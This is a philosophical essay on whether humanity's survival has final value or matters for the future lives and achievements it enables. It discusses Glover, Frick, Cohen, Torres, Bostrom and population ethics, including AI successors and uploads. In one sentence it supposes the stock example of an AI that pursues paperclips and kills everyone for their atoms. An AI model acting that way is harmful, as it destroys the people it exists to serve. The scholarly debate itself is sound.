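# Is humanity's survival valuable for its own sake, or as a step toward something greater?

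## What the question asks

Most people want humanity to go on existing, but philosophers disagree about why they should. Some hold that humanity matters for its own sake, roughly as a person or a great painting might. Others hold that it matters for what it makes possible, such as happy lives, knowledge, art, and a more just society. The dispute is recent, since almost no one in the West believed that humans could die out until the nineteenth century, according to the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*. Educated people pictured nature as a Great Chain of Being that could not lose a link, and Christianity taught that the world would end in a different way. Even after that changed, the disagreement made little practical difference, because only humans could provide the goods that the second group valued. Engineered descendants or conscious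 machines might also provide them, in which case a person's reason for wanting humanity to survive would determine what they could accept in its place.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover described a test case in *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977). Suppose everyone now alive takes a drug that makes them blissfully happy but also infertile. They live out their full lives, none of them minds being childless, and humanity ends when the last of them dies of old age. What, if anything, would be lost?

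Nobody in the story dies early, suffers, or takes the drug against their will. Their bliss also removes a serious real-life complication, which is that the last generation might well be wretched. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) traces that worry from Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* to the contemporary philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that if people knew the end was coming, much of what they care about would lose its value. Glover's last generation feels none of this, so anyone who still thinks something terrible has happened must be thinking of what fails to come afterwards.

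It remains open what the world would lose if people took the drug. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) contrasts two answers: that there is reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived, and that humanity itself has a value which calls for sustaining it. Frick lists Glover's book among the early sources of the first answer, but rejects that answer in favour of the second. Both sides think the world would lose something, though many philosophers think it would lose nothing.

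### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. The distinction is based on the difference between dying and being dead. A person can fear a painful death without being troubled by the thought of no longer existing, or can dread non-existence even if dying would be painless.

An ordinary disaster that ended humanity would both kill people and prevent future generations, which hides how little people may agree about why it would be bad. Torres imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic wiped out humanity. Both say yes, but one is thinking of some eight billion people dying horribly and too soon. The other counts those deaths as well, but thinks the greater loss is everyone who would have lived later, a number that the astronomer Carl Sagan put at 500 trillion if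 humanity lasted another ten million years. The same two people would disagree about Glover's drug.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit illustrated the same disagreement by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because only the second leaves no human future.

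Torres turns Parfit's comparison into a graph, with deaths along the bottom and the badness of the catastrophe up the side. The line climbs as people die, and theories differ over what it does when the last person goes:

- On *equivalence views* it levels off. The badness of extinction is exactly the badness of Going Extinct, and the empty world afterwards adds nothing, since there is nobody in it to be worse off.
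- On *further-loss views* it jumps. Being Extinct is bad in its own right, and how far the line jumps depends on how much one thinks the future would have held.
- On *pro-extinctionist views* it drops. The deaths were bad, but a world without humans is better than one with them.

In Glover's drug case, nobody is harmed before the end, so only the extinction itself is left to judge. An equivalence theorist would find nothing to regret in it. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian of this kind, saw nothing bad in people freely choosing to have no children, even if the species ended as a result. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick disagreed. He had no objection to an individual's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists would welcome the outcome. Many of them are antinatalists, and Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction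 Intuition*, shows that the antinatalist claim is a strong one, since it holds that extinction would be better even if the people who would otherwise have lived had been happy and had made nobody else worse off.

Consent matters more in this case than it may seem to. If somebody slipped the drug into the water supply, many equivalence theorists would object because people who wanted children would have lost the chance. But they would object to what was done to those people, and would make the same objection if the drug had reached only one town. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, considers its central feature to be that everything bad about extinction can be described in ordinary moral terms, without mentioning extinction. This is an attraction of the view, but it also means that the view provides no reason to object to a painless, voluntary extinction, though a great many people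 feel that there is one.

### Kinds of value

For those who do think that Being Extinct is a loss, the next thing to settle is what sort of value has gone.

A bus ticket has *instrumental value*, meaning that it is worth having because of where it gets you. Any other way of getting there would do as well. A thing has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake. Parents often value a child's first drawing this way. A better picture would be just as useful to them, but if the drawing burned, even an exact copy would be little consolation. *Intrinsic value* is a narrower kind of final value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, not on its history or its relation to anything else. The pleasure of a hot bath is a plausible example, since its value seems to lie in how it feels. The drawing's value isn't intrinsic, because it depends on who drew it.

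Philosophers used to treat final and intrinsic value as the same thing. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argued that intrinsic value concerns where a thing's value comes from, while final value concerns whether people value it as an end or as a means. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss the resulting claim that some things have final value without having intrinsic value. The usual examples are a pen that belonged to Abraham Lincoln, a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and a mink coat. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that none of the three can have final value. Even if Tucker is right, it would take a further argument to show that nothing else has final value without intrinsic value. Many writers on the future of humanity say "intrinsic value" when they mean only final value, and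 it is usually safest to read them that way.

Attributing intrinsic value to a species is not strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* notes that some philosophers find it in certain animal species and in untouched wilderness.

These distinctions matter once a successor appears, meaning a non-human or posthuman being or civilisation that takes humanity's place in the future. If humanity's value is instrumental, humans matter only for what they bring about, as a bus ticket matters only for the journey. A successor that produced as much happiness or understanding would be just as good, and one that produced more would be better. The only thing to regret would be any harm done during the transition.

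If humanity has final value, it is harder to say whether something else could replace it. Suppose the value is intrinsic and rests on capacities such as reasoning, moral judgement and making art. A machine civilisation with the same capacities might then be valuable in the same way, but it wouldn't follow that the machines made up for the loss of humans. A museum that loses one great painting and acquires another has still lost a painting. Whether that should trouble anyone depends on whether valuing a thing means wanting as much of its kind as possible or wanting to look after the thing itself. Suppose instead that the value depends partly on history, as with the child's drawing. Then even a perfect duplicate of humanity, assembled from scratch elsewhere, would lack that value. Machines that had grown out of human culture are a harder case, because some of that history could count as theirs.

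People's values also affect what they mean by "humanity". Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, shows this with hypothetical futures. In one, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and with it language, science and art. In another, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. *Homo sapiens* survives in both, yet many people would hesitate to say that humanity does. This suggests that "humanity" refers to what humans can do and achieve at least as much as to humans as animals.

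If humanity consists of certain abilities, then minds copied from brains onto computers, or artificial minds that were conscious from the start, could continue humanity after the last human died. Nick Bostrom accepts this and defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Toby Ord likewise extends the word to any new kinds of moral agents that humans create. Finneron-Burns instead defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By that definition, the virus would end humanity, and so would the replacement of humans by machines. Anyone who adopts this definition has to explain why the bodies matter. Finneron-Burns suggests that they may matter only from the human point of view, because people feel a kinship with their own kind.

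### Extinction with and without successors

Because "humanity" can be read this broadly, "human extinction" is ambiguous too. Torres (2023) distinguishes at least six meanings of it in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. Two matter most here. *Terminal extinction* happens when *Homo sapiens* ceases to exist for good, whether or not anything succeeds it. *Final extinction* also requires that it leave no successors.

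Suppose computer scientists create a population of intelligent machines that run their own cities and laboratories. Over some generations humans have fewer and fewer children, until no humans are left, and the machines carry on. This is terminal extinction, because the human species has died out, but it isn't final extinction, because the machines are still there. Final extinction always involves terminal extinction, as Torres points out in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*.

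A successor need not be an improvement, or even tolerable. In a stock example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone for their atoms. That AI would be a successor in Torres's sense, because it comes after humans and outlasts them. Torres therefore adds *normative extinction*, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Unlike the other two terms, this one includes a value judgement, so two people could agree on every fact about a machine civilisation and still disagree about whether normative extinction had taken place.

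The sentence "I oppose human extinction" therefore conveys very little until the speaker explains what they mean. Torres cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Someone could oppose human extinction in that sense while working to replace *Homo sapiens*, and would seem to agree with people who would be appalled by that plan.

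Torres thinks this confusion has done political harm. In Truthdig, Torres argues that nearly everyone in a group of movements influential in Silicon Valley either wants the species gone once successors arrive or doesn't care whether it survives. Torres calls this indifference "extinction neutralism". The movements include transhumanism, which aims to transform humans by technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Torres adds that the species would disappear in practice even if people were merely indifferent, because successors would have better uses for the resources that humans consume. The ambiguity is real, but the practical claim is a forecast of how successors would behave, and people can define "human" broadly without accepting that forecast. Torres concedes that Ord, one of the main targets, never says that the species should end.

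In a variation on Glover's case, everyone still takes the drug, but the last generation leaves behind a civilisation of conscious machines that live well and continue science and art. Some people who found the original case terrible will find this one acceptable, or even splendid. Others will think it is hardly any better. Both groups gave the same answer to the original case, so that answer doesn't show which view a person holds.

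Humans might also survive but no longer decide what happens. Torres mentions "legacy humans" living alongside posthumans, perhaps as pets, though there are gentler versions. There are therefore four broad outcomes to compare. *Replacement* is the usual word for a change after which successors exist and humans do not. In a *handover*, humans survive but AI directs the future.

| Outcome | Do humans exist? | Who directs the future? | Kind of extinction |
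|---|---|---|---|
| No one is left | No | No one | Terminal and final |
| Successors only (replacement) | No | The successors | Terminal, not final |
| Humans under AI direction (handover) | Yes | AI | Neither |
| Humans in charge | Yes | Humans | Neither |

The rows show who exists and who decides, but not how well things go. "Successors only" covers both the paperclip maker and the flourishing machine scientists. "Humans in charge" includes a world government that keeps everyone in misery, though Finneron-Burns suspects most people would say that humanity had not survived in that future. Knowing which row is best is also not enough. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even people who are confident that survival is good need to know how good it is, because that affects how much effort to put into preventing extinction rather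 than into other things.

Frick and others think that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that the right response to this value is to keep humanity going. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, summed over all lives, so its adherents value survival mainly for the future lives it allows. Others value survival for future achievements. Some philosophers think the reasons for survival lie in the interests of people alive now. Derek Shiller argues that humans should make way for artificial beings if those beings would live significantly better lives. Successionists, who regard replacement by AI as acceptable or good, often describe humanity as one stage in a larger process. Defenders of partiality hold that people may give extra weight to humans because humans are their own kind, which critics condemn as speciesism. People who agree that humans should survive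 still disagree about whether survival is enough if AI directs the future.

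## Humanity valued for its own sake

Frick thinks the people in Glover's story had a moral reason not to take the drug, even though it harmed none of them. His case for this, the Argument from the Final Value of Humanity, begins with humans' capacity to speak complex languages, reason, respond to moral considerations, make and enjoy art and music, pursue science and have a sense of their own history. He argues that a species with these capacities is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder or a great work of art is.

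The next step in the argument is that someone who properly values such a thing will be disposed to preserve it. Humanity lasts only if each generation brings up another, so each generation has a moral reason to see that humanity outlives it. This reason applies to people collectively, so it doesn't imply that any particular couple must have children. A language can likewise survive even if many of its speakers have no children.

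The argument requires that humanity has final value and that final value calls for preservation. It doesn't need the premise of the rival answer that Frick rejects, which is that every extra happy life makes the world better.

### Valuing, preserving and cherishing

Frick draws on a 2007 article by Samuel Scheffler about immigration and culture to link valuing things with preserving them. Scheffler finds it hard to make sense of a person who values things but in general sees no reason to sustain them or carry them into the future. If a man says he treasures his village's dialect but doesn't care that children no longer learn it, his neighbours will doubt that he treasures it.

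The qualifier "in general" matters because some valuable things ought to end. People who love a firework display don't want it to go on all night, and a novel can be better for stopping where it does. A critic could therefore accept that humanity has final value and still think it is more like a novel than a dialect. Frick's comparison with cultures is more natural, since a culture has no set ending, but the link between valuing something and preserving it doesn't by itself show that humanity is like a culture in this respect.

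Even if valuing humanity means wanting it to last, a person might give it up for something better. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) offers a reply in *Rescuing conservatism*, where he defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. One can say of a new coat, "I'll value this until something better comes along", but nobody can say in the same way that they will cherish something until then. They may in fact stop cherishing it, but anyone who announces this as a plan doesn't cherish it in the first place.

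Cohen thinks that a person who cares only about the amount of value in the world never has reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing as such, only a failure to replace it. Suppose a museum grinds up an old statue because a sculptor needs the material for a slightly better one. The museum now contains more beauty, but the curators have treated the old statue as a container for beauty, to be discarded when a better container turned up.

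Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains. A person can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, as with a wedding ring. Frick's argument needs the first, since it is meant to give anyone some reason to want humanity to last, even a visitor from another planet with no tie to humans. Loyalty to one's own species is a separate reason. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, notes that the bias toward keeping the existing thing is "non-absolute" in either case, so a large enough improvement could outweigh it.

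Other philosophers share Cohen's reaction to such cases but explain it differently, and their explanations have different consequences for humanity:

- Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that someone who wants to maximise value can accommodate many of the examples by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its final value. An old statue then outscores its replacement. Humanity would also get credit for its history, but a sufficiently splendid successor could still outscore it.
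- Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the reason to people's attachments, because it is painful to lose what has become part of one's life. That explains much of the reluctance to see humanity end, but it has little to say about Glover's case, where the drug has removed the pain.
- Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, favours an "object-affecting" account. The name echoes the idea in ethics that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. Destroying a statue is bad for that statue, whereas a statue that nobody has carved yet loses nothing if nobody ever carves it. Likewise humanity would lose by its extinction, and a successor that doesn't exist yet would lose nothing if humans declined to make it.

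Of the three, Nebel's explanation fits Frick's argument best, because it makes existing things matter in a way that possible replacements don't. It also treats humanity as something that can suffer a loss beyond the losses of individual people, and not everyone will accept that.

### Rhinoceroses and jazz

In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman accepts that species can be valuable but doubts that this gives anyone a reason to prolong them. Even if it is good that white rhinoceroses exist, it hardly follows that the world would be better with ten times as many alive at once. Lenman asks why, then, it should be better to have more of them spread out over time. Every species dies out eventually, and when history is viewed as a whole from outside, it is hard to see why a later extinction would be better.

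His other example is jazz. The world is better for having jazz in it, but few people regret that the sixteenth century had none. If that absence is no loss, it is hard to see why the absence of jazz from some future century would be one.

Frick replies that both examples rest on a mistake about what people care about when they value something. They care about its *ongoing instantiation*, meaning that instances of it continue to exist, and not about how many there are. Cherishing, protecting, respecting and savouring are all ways of responding to final value, and none of them involves wanting as many instances as possible. A lover of white rhinoceroses can be content with a healthy herd and still be appalled at the prospect of the last one dying.

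This answers the rhinoceros example. The jazz example is harder because there was no jazz at all in the sixteenth century, so the reply has to rely on the difference between something that hasn't started and something that stops. Nobody in 1550 had any jazz to look after, but if the last players alive today were growing old without pupils, anyone who loved the music would have something to save. Cohen's bias is similar, since it favours valuable things that already exist.

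Lenman can reply that this difference appears only from inside history. Cholbi, another philosopher, reports that Lenman thinks extinction can seem bad only from a "generation-centered perspective". But Frick is asking what reasons people have, and people are always inside history. Frick's reply doesn't show that a universe with a longer human history is better than one with a shorter one, but a theory about what humans should do with the humanity they have inherited doesn't need to show that.

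Frick says that valuing something doesn't commit us to wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns argues that "instances" here must mean individual humans, because there is only one humanity, even if its members live on several planets. But humans die, and if respect for their value never required anyone to create more of them, humanity could end without anyone having failed to respect it. She contrasts humanity with the Great Sphinx of Giza, which can last without anybody building a second one. Humanity is more like a forest. People who want to keep a forest needn't plant other forests, but they have to replace the trees.

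I think Frick could accept the forest example as an amendment to his view. He can agree that each generation must create some new people but deny that it must create as many as possible. He would then need to explain how many are enough, and his remarks on population size suggest an answer. The aim is for humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", and not merely that it "grimly soldiers on". By that test, a few thousand people barely surviving would be too few, and a crowded, miserable planet would have too many.

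Owen Clifton raises a more awkward problem in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (2025). Many philosophers deny that we should create people so that there will be more happiness. They hold that we have reason to make people happy, but no reason to make happy people. Frick defended a version of this claim in his doctoral thesis. Clifton turns it against the view that extinction matters because it would end rational activity. He argues that we have reason to make people rational, for example by teaching them, but no reason to make rational people.

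A defender of Frick can answer that we should preserve humanity itself, as a particular thing that already exists, and that rational activity is only what makes it worth preserving. People restore an old cathedral because it is beautiful, without thinking that they should build beautiful things wherever there is room. I think this answer works, but only if "ongoing instantiation" means that humanity itself goes on, and then someone has to say what humanity is. If the phrase means only that reason, art and science go on somewhere, Clifton's objection applies and machines might do the job as well as people.

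### How much is humanity worth?

Frick argues that people have a reason to preserve humanity but does not say how strong it is. He does say that if our descendants' lives were not worth living, the reason "would presumably be outweighed or cancelled". An outweighed reason still counts for something, so a merciful extinction would be right but also a real loss, whereas a cancelled reason no longer counts at all. He also does not say how bad the lives would have to be, or how many would have to be that bad.

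Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, bases an objection on this silence. He targets any "additional value view", on which the continued existence of humanity has some value beyond the welfare of future people. Examples include Frick's view, Scheffler's view that the value of humanity gives us reason to extend the chain of generations, and Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard's proposal that extinction would wrong the people who made sacrifices for posterity. The rival "welfare aggregation view" holds that the value of the future is exactly the total welfare of the lives in it.

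Fanciullo compares extinction, with humanity dying out gently in about 2200, to futures in which people carry on indefinitely. He expects both camps to agree that extinction is better if everyone's life would be miserable forever, or even just barely not worth living. If every life would be just barely worth living, both camps should prefer survival. But making the lives in this last future slightly worse, one at a time, eventually produces the future in which every life is just barely not worth living. Somewhere along the way survival stops being better than extinction, and the two camps have to say where.

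Fanciullo's futures contain indefinitely many people, but the difficulty is easier to see with small numbers. Suppose a future contains 1,000 lives, each worth either +1 or −1. On the welfare aggregation view, survival and extinction are equally good when there are 500 of each. If humanity is worth an extra 200, they are equally good when there are 400 good lives and 600 bad ones, which add up to −200. If humanity is worth an extra 50, they are equally good at 475 and 525.

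Fanciullo sees no principled reason why 200, or 50, would be the right figure. A defender might refuse to let humanity's value make up for any overall suffering, so that survival becomes worse than extinction as soon as there are 499 good lives and 501 bad ones. But then, he argues, humanity's value is no greater than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad life, and it is a mystery why anyone should care about it.

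He also considers a subtler way out. One might think that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but that they weren't exactly equal either, because one more good paper wouldn't have put Einstein ahead. Parfit called this relation "imprecise equality". Survival in a slightly unhappy world and extinction might also be imprecisely equal. Fanciullo accepts that this is coherent but thinks it only moves the problem, because at some point along the sequence survival must go from imprecisely equal to plainly worse than extinction, and nobody can say why that happens at one life and not the next.

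Defenders can reply that almost everyone who values more than one kind of thing is in the same position. Someone who values both old churches and hospitals can't derive the exchange rate between them, but that is a poor reason to conclude that the churches are worthless. Fanciullo concedes that he hasn't shown additional value views to be false. There may be a fact about where the line falls that we can't discover. He argues that this should make us suspicious of the views when a simpler theory always gives a clear answer. I doubt that clarity should count for so much, because the simpler theory gets it by leaving out the additional value in dispute.

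The other reply addresses the charge that a value which disappears when lives go badly must be tiny. Fanciullo later considered this idea more sympathetically in *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), which separates "outright" value views from "conditional" ones, on which humanity has its additional value only under some condition, such as people's lives going well enough. He now concludes that the recent objections damage the outright views but miss many conditional ones, though these still face a challenge of their own.

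Comparing survival with extinction tests only whether a future is better than nothing, so it shows little about how valuable a good future is. Suppose the lives in a human future add up to +300 and those in a machine future to +400. If a flourishing humanity has an additional value of 200, the human future is better, at 500. That additional value could decide whether humans should make way for successors, even if it would be absent in a wretched world.

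Conditional views also have odd implications. If the whole 200 disappears when the balance of welfare turns negative, one slightly worse life can eliminate all of humanity's additional value. Letting the value shrink gradually as lives get worse would avoid this sudden loss and fit Frick's talk of flourishing, although the rate would be another number that nobody knows how to set.

### What has to survive

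At the end of his article, Frick imagines humans who live like mayflies, in generations that never meet. Each generation starts from scratch, without knowing that there was ever another. He writes that the species survives, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

The people in this story could be intelligent. Each generation might invent its own music, work out some geometry and argue about justice, but nothing is handed down, so nobody improves on an earlier theorem or sings a grandparent's song. If humanity is lost here, it must consist of more than clever individuals, and the sense of history seems more important than its place at the end of Frick's list of human capacities suggests.

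Finneron-Burns reads the case as evidence that people think of humanity as a kind of corporate body, separate from the humans alive at any time. She finds the same idea in Toby Ord, who describes human cooperation as forming "something greater than ourselves" and writes of "our future" and "our potential". She says she is forty and can expect about forty-three more years, in which she is unlikely to make a scientific discovery or sing at the Royal Opera House, yet Ord's "our" includes her. On this view, humanity could remain the same thing after all its present members had died, as an orchestra can outlive all its founding players.

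This view explains why humanity might be worth preserving in addition to the people in it, but it allows humanity's interests to conflict with theirs. Finneron-Burns gives the example of drastic cuts in consumption to prevent a climate catastrophe, which might help humanity survive longer but make actual people's lives worse. She is unsure whether humanity's value could ever justify serious suffering for those people.

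In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli takes "humanity" to mean "us", that is, you, me and the rest of us added together, and asks what sort of thing each of us is. *Animalism* is the view that we are organisms of the species *Homo sapiens*. On the *psychological approach*, we are minds or selves, which currently depend on human bodies. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would go with it, and that intuition favours the psychological approach.

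If we are animals, no machine without a biological body can be one of us. If we are minds, whether a machine can be one of us depends on what minds require. Some theories say that consciousness needs living tissue, which would also exclude ordinary computers. Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not by what it is made of, so a conscious AI with the right kind of memories, plans and continuity could count as one of us. Sauchelli calls such AIs "perhaps our exceptionally gifted brethren", though he doubts that any current AI qualifies, because he isn't convinced that the relevant kind of consciousness is possible in digital form.

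The psychological approach also adds to the list of disasters. Sauchelli notes that if continuity of memory is essential to us, an event that broke that continuity for everyone could threaten our existence without harming anyone's body. Something similar happens between mayfly generations, except that the individuals also die.

His approach leaves a gap, though. Even if an AI is a mind, as I am, its survival doesn't mean that humanity survives. Conscious beings on a distant planet might have minds much like ours, but we wouldn't say that humanity had survived because they had. A newborn child isn't a continuation of any earlier mind either, yet it plainly belongs to humanity. Unlike the aliens, the child has a connection with the people who came before it, who bore it, named it and will teach it to talk.

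### Enhancement, uploads and heirs

Suppose parents make small genetic changes to their children, each generation a little healthier and cleverer than the last, until biologists would no longer classify anyone as *Homo sapiens*. This would be terminal extinction, but it is hard to identify a moment at which something valuable was lost. Latin likewise turned into Italian without any generation speaking a different language from its children. Hilary Greaves thinks that continued evolution into a new species would be no cause for concern in itself, and an animalist can agree by widening "us" to cover any biological species suitably descended from ours. Sauchelli considers this amendment but wonders whether such an open-ended property could be what we are.

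On Cohen's view, deliberate enhancement is more open to objection than evolution. Besides the two ways of valuing, he more briefly defends the idea that we must accept some things as given and shouldn't try to shape everything. Someone persuaded by this could object to redesigning children even if humanity survived the process intact. They would be objecting to the designers' attitude, so the objection would apply to the first small change as much as to the last.

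The widened form of animalism has a problem when the changes stop being biological. In one of Sauchelli's cases, the environment deteriorates so badly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. They keep their memories and their friends, and might return to biological bodies later. The animalist has to call this extinction, and Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree. I disagree too, at least where the same people wake up each morning and carry on with what they were doing.

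Uploading a mind onto a computer removes the brain as well. If it works, it preserves the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. If functionalism is true and everyone uploads, humanity may lose its bodies but keep all its members. Frick's argument would then give little reason to object, since the capacities he lists and humanity's shared history would continue. If functionalism is false, the uploads might be copies of people who have died, or might not be conscious at all. Whether the final-value argument counts against uploading therefore depends on questions in the philosophy of mind.

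Finneron-Burns includes human bodies in her definition of humanity, so she would count even successful uploading as humanity's end. Sauchelli finds her appeal to kinship inadequate, because if that feeling is to guide policy, there should be a good reason for it to matter to us. Cohen offers one possible reason, which is that people can cherish the embodied life they have without proving that it is the best available. This supports keeping human bodies, but it doesn't show that humanity would no longer exist without them.

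AI that learns from human culture is a different case, because no human being turns into it. Lavazza (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, holds that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" and that we should preserve them. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought them close to extinction, he thinks humanoid robots that had learned to imitate our salient characteristics might "preserve and hand down" that value. He suggests letting an algorithm choose which characteristics to pass on.

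Such robots would have some of the connection to humanity that the distant aliens lack. They might play jazz because people had played it first, and know whose tunes they were. In that respect they would continue humanity better than Frick's mayfly people, who are human but remember nothing. But a tradition can outlive the people who began it. Scholars still read Virgil, but it would be strange to tell an ancient Roman that Rome had therefore survived. Similarly, the robots could inherit human culture, and the end of the humans would still be a loss.

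In Lavazza's scenario, humans are already close to extinction, so leaving an heir takes nothing from them. The choice is harder if people propose to build the heir and step aside while humanity could still survive. Cohen's point about cherishing counts against doing that even if the machines would live better lives. But the bias he defends isn't absolute, and Frick doesn't say how much better the machines' lives would have to be to outweigh it.

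## Humanity valued for the future lives and achievements it makes possible

Frick proposed the final value of humanity as an alternative to an older argument, which he calls the Argument from Additional Lives. On that argument, what is bad about the drug in Glover's story is that it prevents a great many happy lives. Set out in steps, it is roughly this:

1. Other things being equal, an additional happy life makes the world better.
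2. If humanity survives, there will be vastly more happy lives than if it dies out.
3. People have a moral reason to make the world better.
4. Therefore people have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives, and the more happy lives there would be, the stronger the reason.

Few people reject the third step outright, although many think that promises, rights and personal ties can outweigh it. The second step is a forecast. Most of the philosophical dispute concerns the first step. It follows from the total view, on which a life worth +10 adds 10 to the total value whether it is the first or the trillionth. Mogensen remarks that the total view makes it very simple to explain why extinction would be so bad, because most of the loss would be descendants who never came to exist.

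On this view, it doesn't matter when people live, either. Gregory Kavka, who defended the argument in the 1970s, illustrated this with two planets. In a simple version of the case, ten billion happy people could live at the same time, half on Earth and half on a second planet, or they could all live on Earth, five billion in one generation and five billion in the next. If each life is just as good either way, then on the total view the two histories are equally good, even though humanity lasts twice as long in the second.

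Someone who would be glad to learn of five billion happy people on a distant planet has a reason to be equally glad of another generation here. But someone who feels no urge to fill empty planets, yet would be appalled if there were no next generation, must care about something besides the number of happy lives.

Many people seem to be in the second position. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between a long history with a small population, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, and a short history with a large population, such as a billion at a time for 300 years. People preferred the long history, although the total number of people and the total happiness were the same in both. We would expect this result if people value humanity's continuation in the way Frick describes. Some participants may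 also have assumed that a longer history would achieve more, whatever the instructions held fixed.

### The size of the future

The argument gets its force from the number of people who could live in the future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated this number for the supercluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It has about 10¹³ stars, and if each could support ten billion biological humans, 10²³ people could be alive at once. He also made an estimate for minds running on computers. If the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind needs about 10¹⁷, each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸.

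Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed in expanding into space, although every century of delay forgoes an enormous number of lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose only a small fraction of the lives they could support, whereas extinction would lose all of them. By his reckoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

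Bostrom later gave a much more cautious figure of at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length, which Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) quote in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of public attitudes. Earth would reach that figure if it supported a billion people at a time for a billion years, each living for a century. Even on this figure, the deaths of all eight billion people now alive would be less than a millionth of the loss. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth ten billion lives, more than the world's population.

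The larger estimates of future population assume digital minds instead of biological humans. Bostrom's digital estimate includes 10¹⁵ times as many minds as his biological one, so anyone who cares mainly about the number of future minds has a strong reason to want most of them to live on computers.

Ord makes a similar case based on humanity's potential. He thinks humanity is passing through a few unusually dangerous centuries, and that beyond them lies "something extraordinarily vast and valuable" that would make all of history so far seem a prelude. But he is describing what our descendants could do, which he calls "potential, not prophecy". Mogensen observes that a pessimist can agree with Ord about the potential and still expect people to squander it. Parfit was similarly cautious when he wrote, late in life, that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

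### Adding people and helping people

Couples deciding whether to have a child may think about their own happiness, their other children and perhaps the planet. Few think that staying childless would withhold a benefit from the world, even if they expect that the child would be happy. This reflects the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. If the intuition is correct, the first step of the Argument from Additional Lives is false. Most people who accept it also think that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, a combination philosophers call the procreation asymmetry.

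John Broome has argued that neutrality is much stranger than it looks, because it can't mean that a world with an extra person is exactly as good as the same world without them. If it did, adding Ben with a life worth 5 would leave the world exactly as good as before, and so would adding him with a life worth 6. The world where Ben's life is worth 6 would then be no better than the world where it is worth 5, which is absurd. Defenders of neutrality therefore have to say that the worlds with and without Ben are not equally good, even though neither is better than the other.

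That avoids the absurdity but leads to another problem, which Mogensen sets out with these numbers:

| Outcome | Ann's lifetime well-being | Ben's lifetime well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Ben never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

C is better than B because the same two people exist in both, and C has a higher total, shared equally. By neutrality, B is not worse than A, since the only difference is that in B Ben exists and has a life worth living. So C is not worse than A either. If C were worse than A, then B would be too, because B is worse than C.

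Yet the move from A to C hurts Ann, who goes down from 5 to 4, and otherwise only adds a happy person, which was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things. He thinks this defeats the purpose of the intuition, which was to let us ignore changes in population when deciding what to do. We can't ignore added people if adding them can cancel a harm to Ann.

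Frick keeps neutrality and rejects the assumption that makes the result look paradoxical, which is that a bad change and a neutral change must add up to a bad change. He calls this assumption the decomposition principle. It would follow from simple arithmetic only if "neutral" meant zero, and Broome's first problem shows that it can't mean that here.

Frick also argues that people who accept neutrality cannot keep the decomposition principle without contradicting impartiality, the requirement that a world's value not depend on which people have the good and bad lives in it. For example, in world A, Ann has a life worth 5 and Ben never exists. In D, Ann has 4 and Ben has 6. Ann has lost something and the addition of Ben is neutral, so by the decomposition principle D is worse than A. In E, Ben has 5 and Ann never exists. Compared with D, Ben has lost something and the absence of Ann is neutral,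 so E is worse than D. It follows that E is worse than A. But impartiality requires A and E to be equally good, because each contains one person with a life worth 5 and they differ only in whether that person is Ann or Ben.

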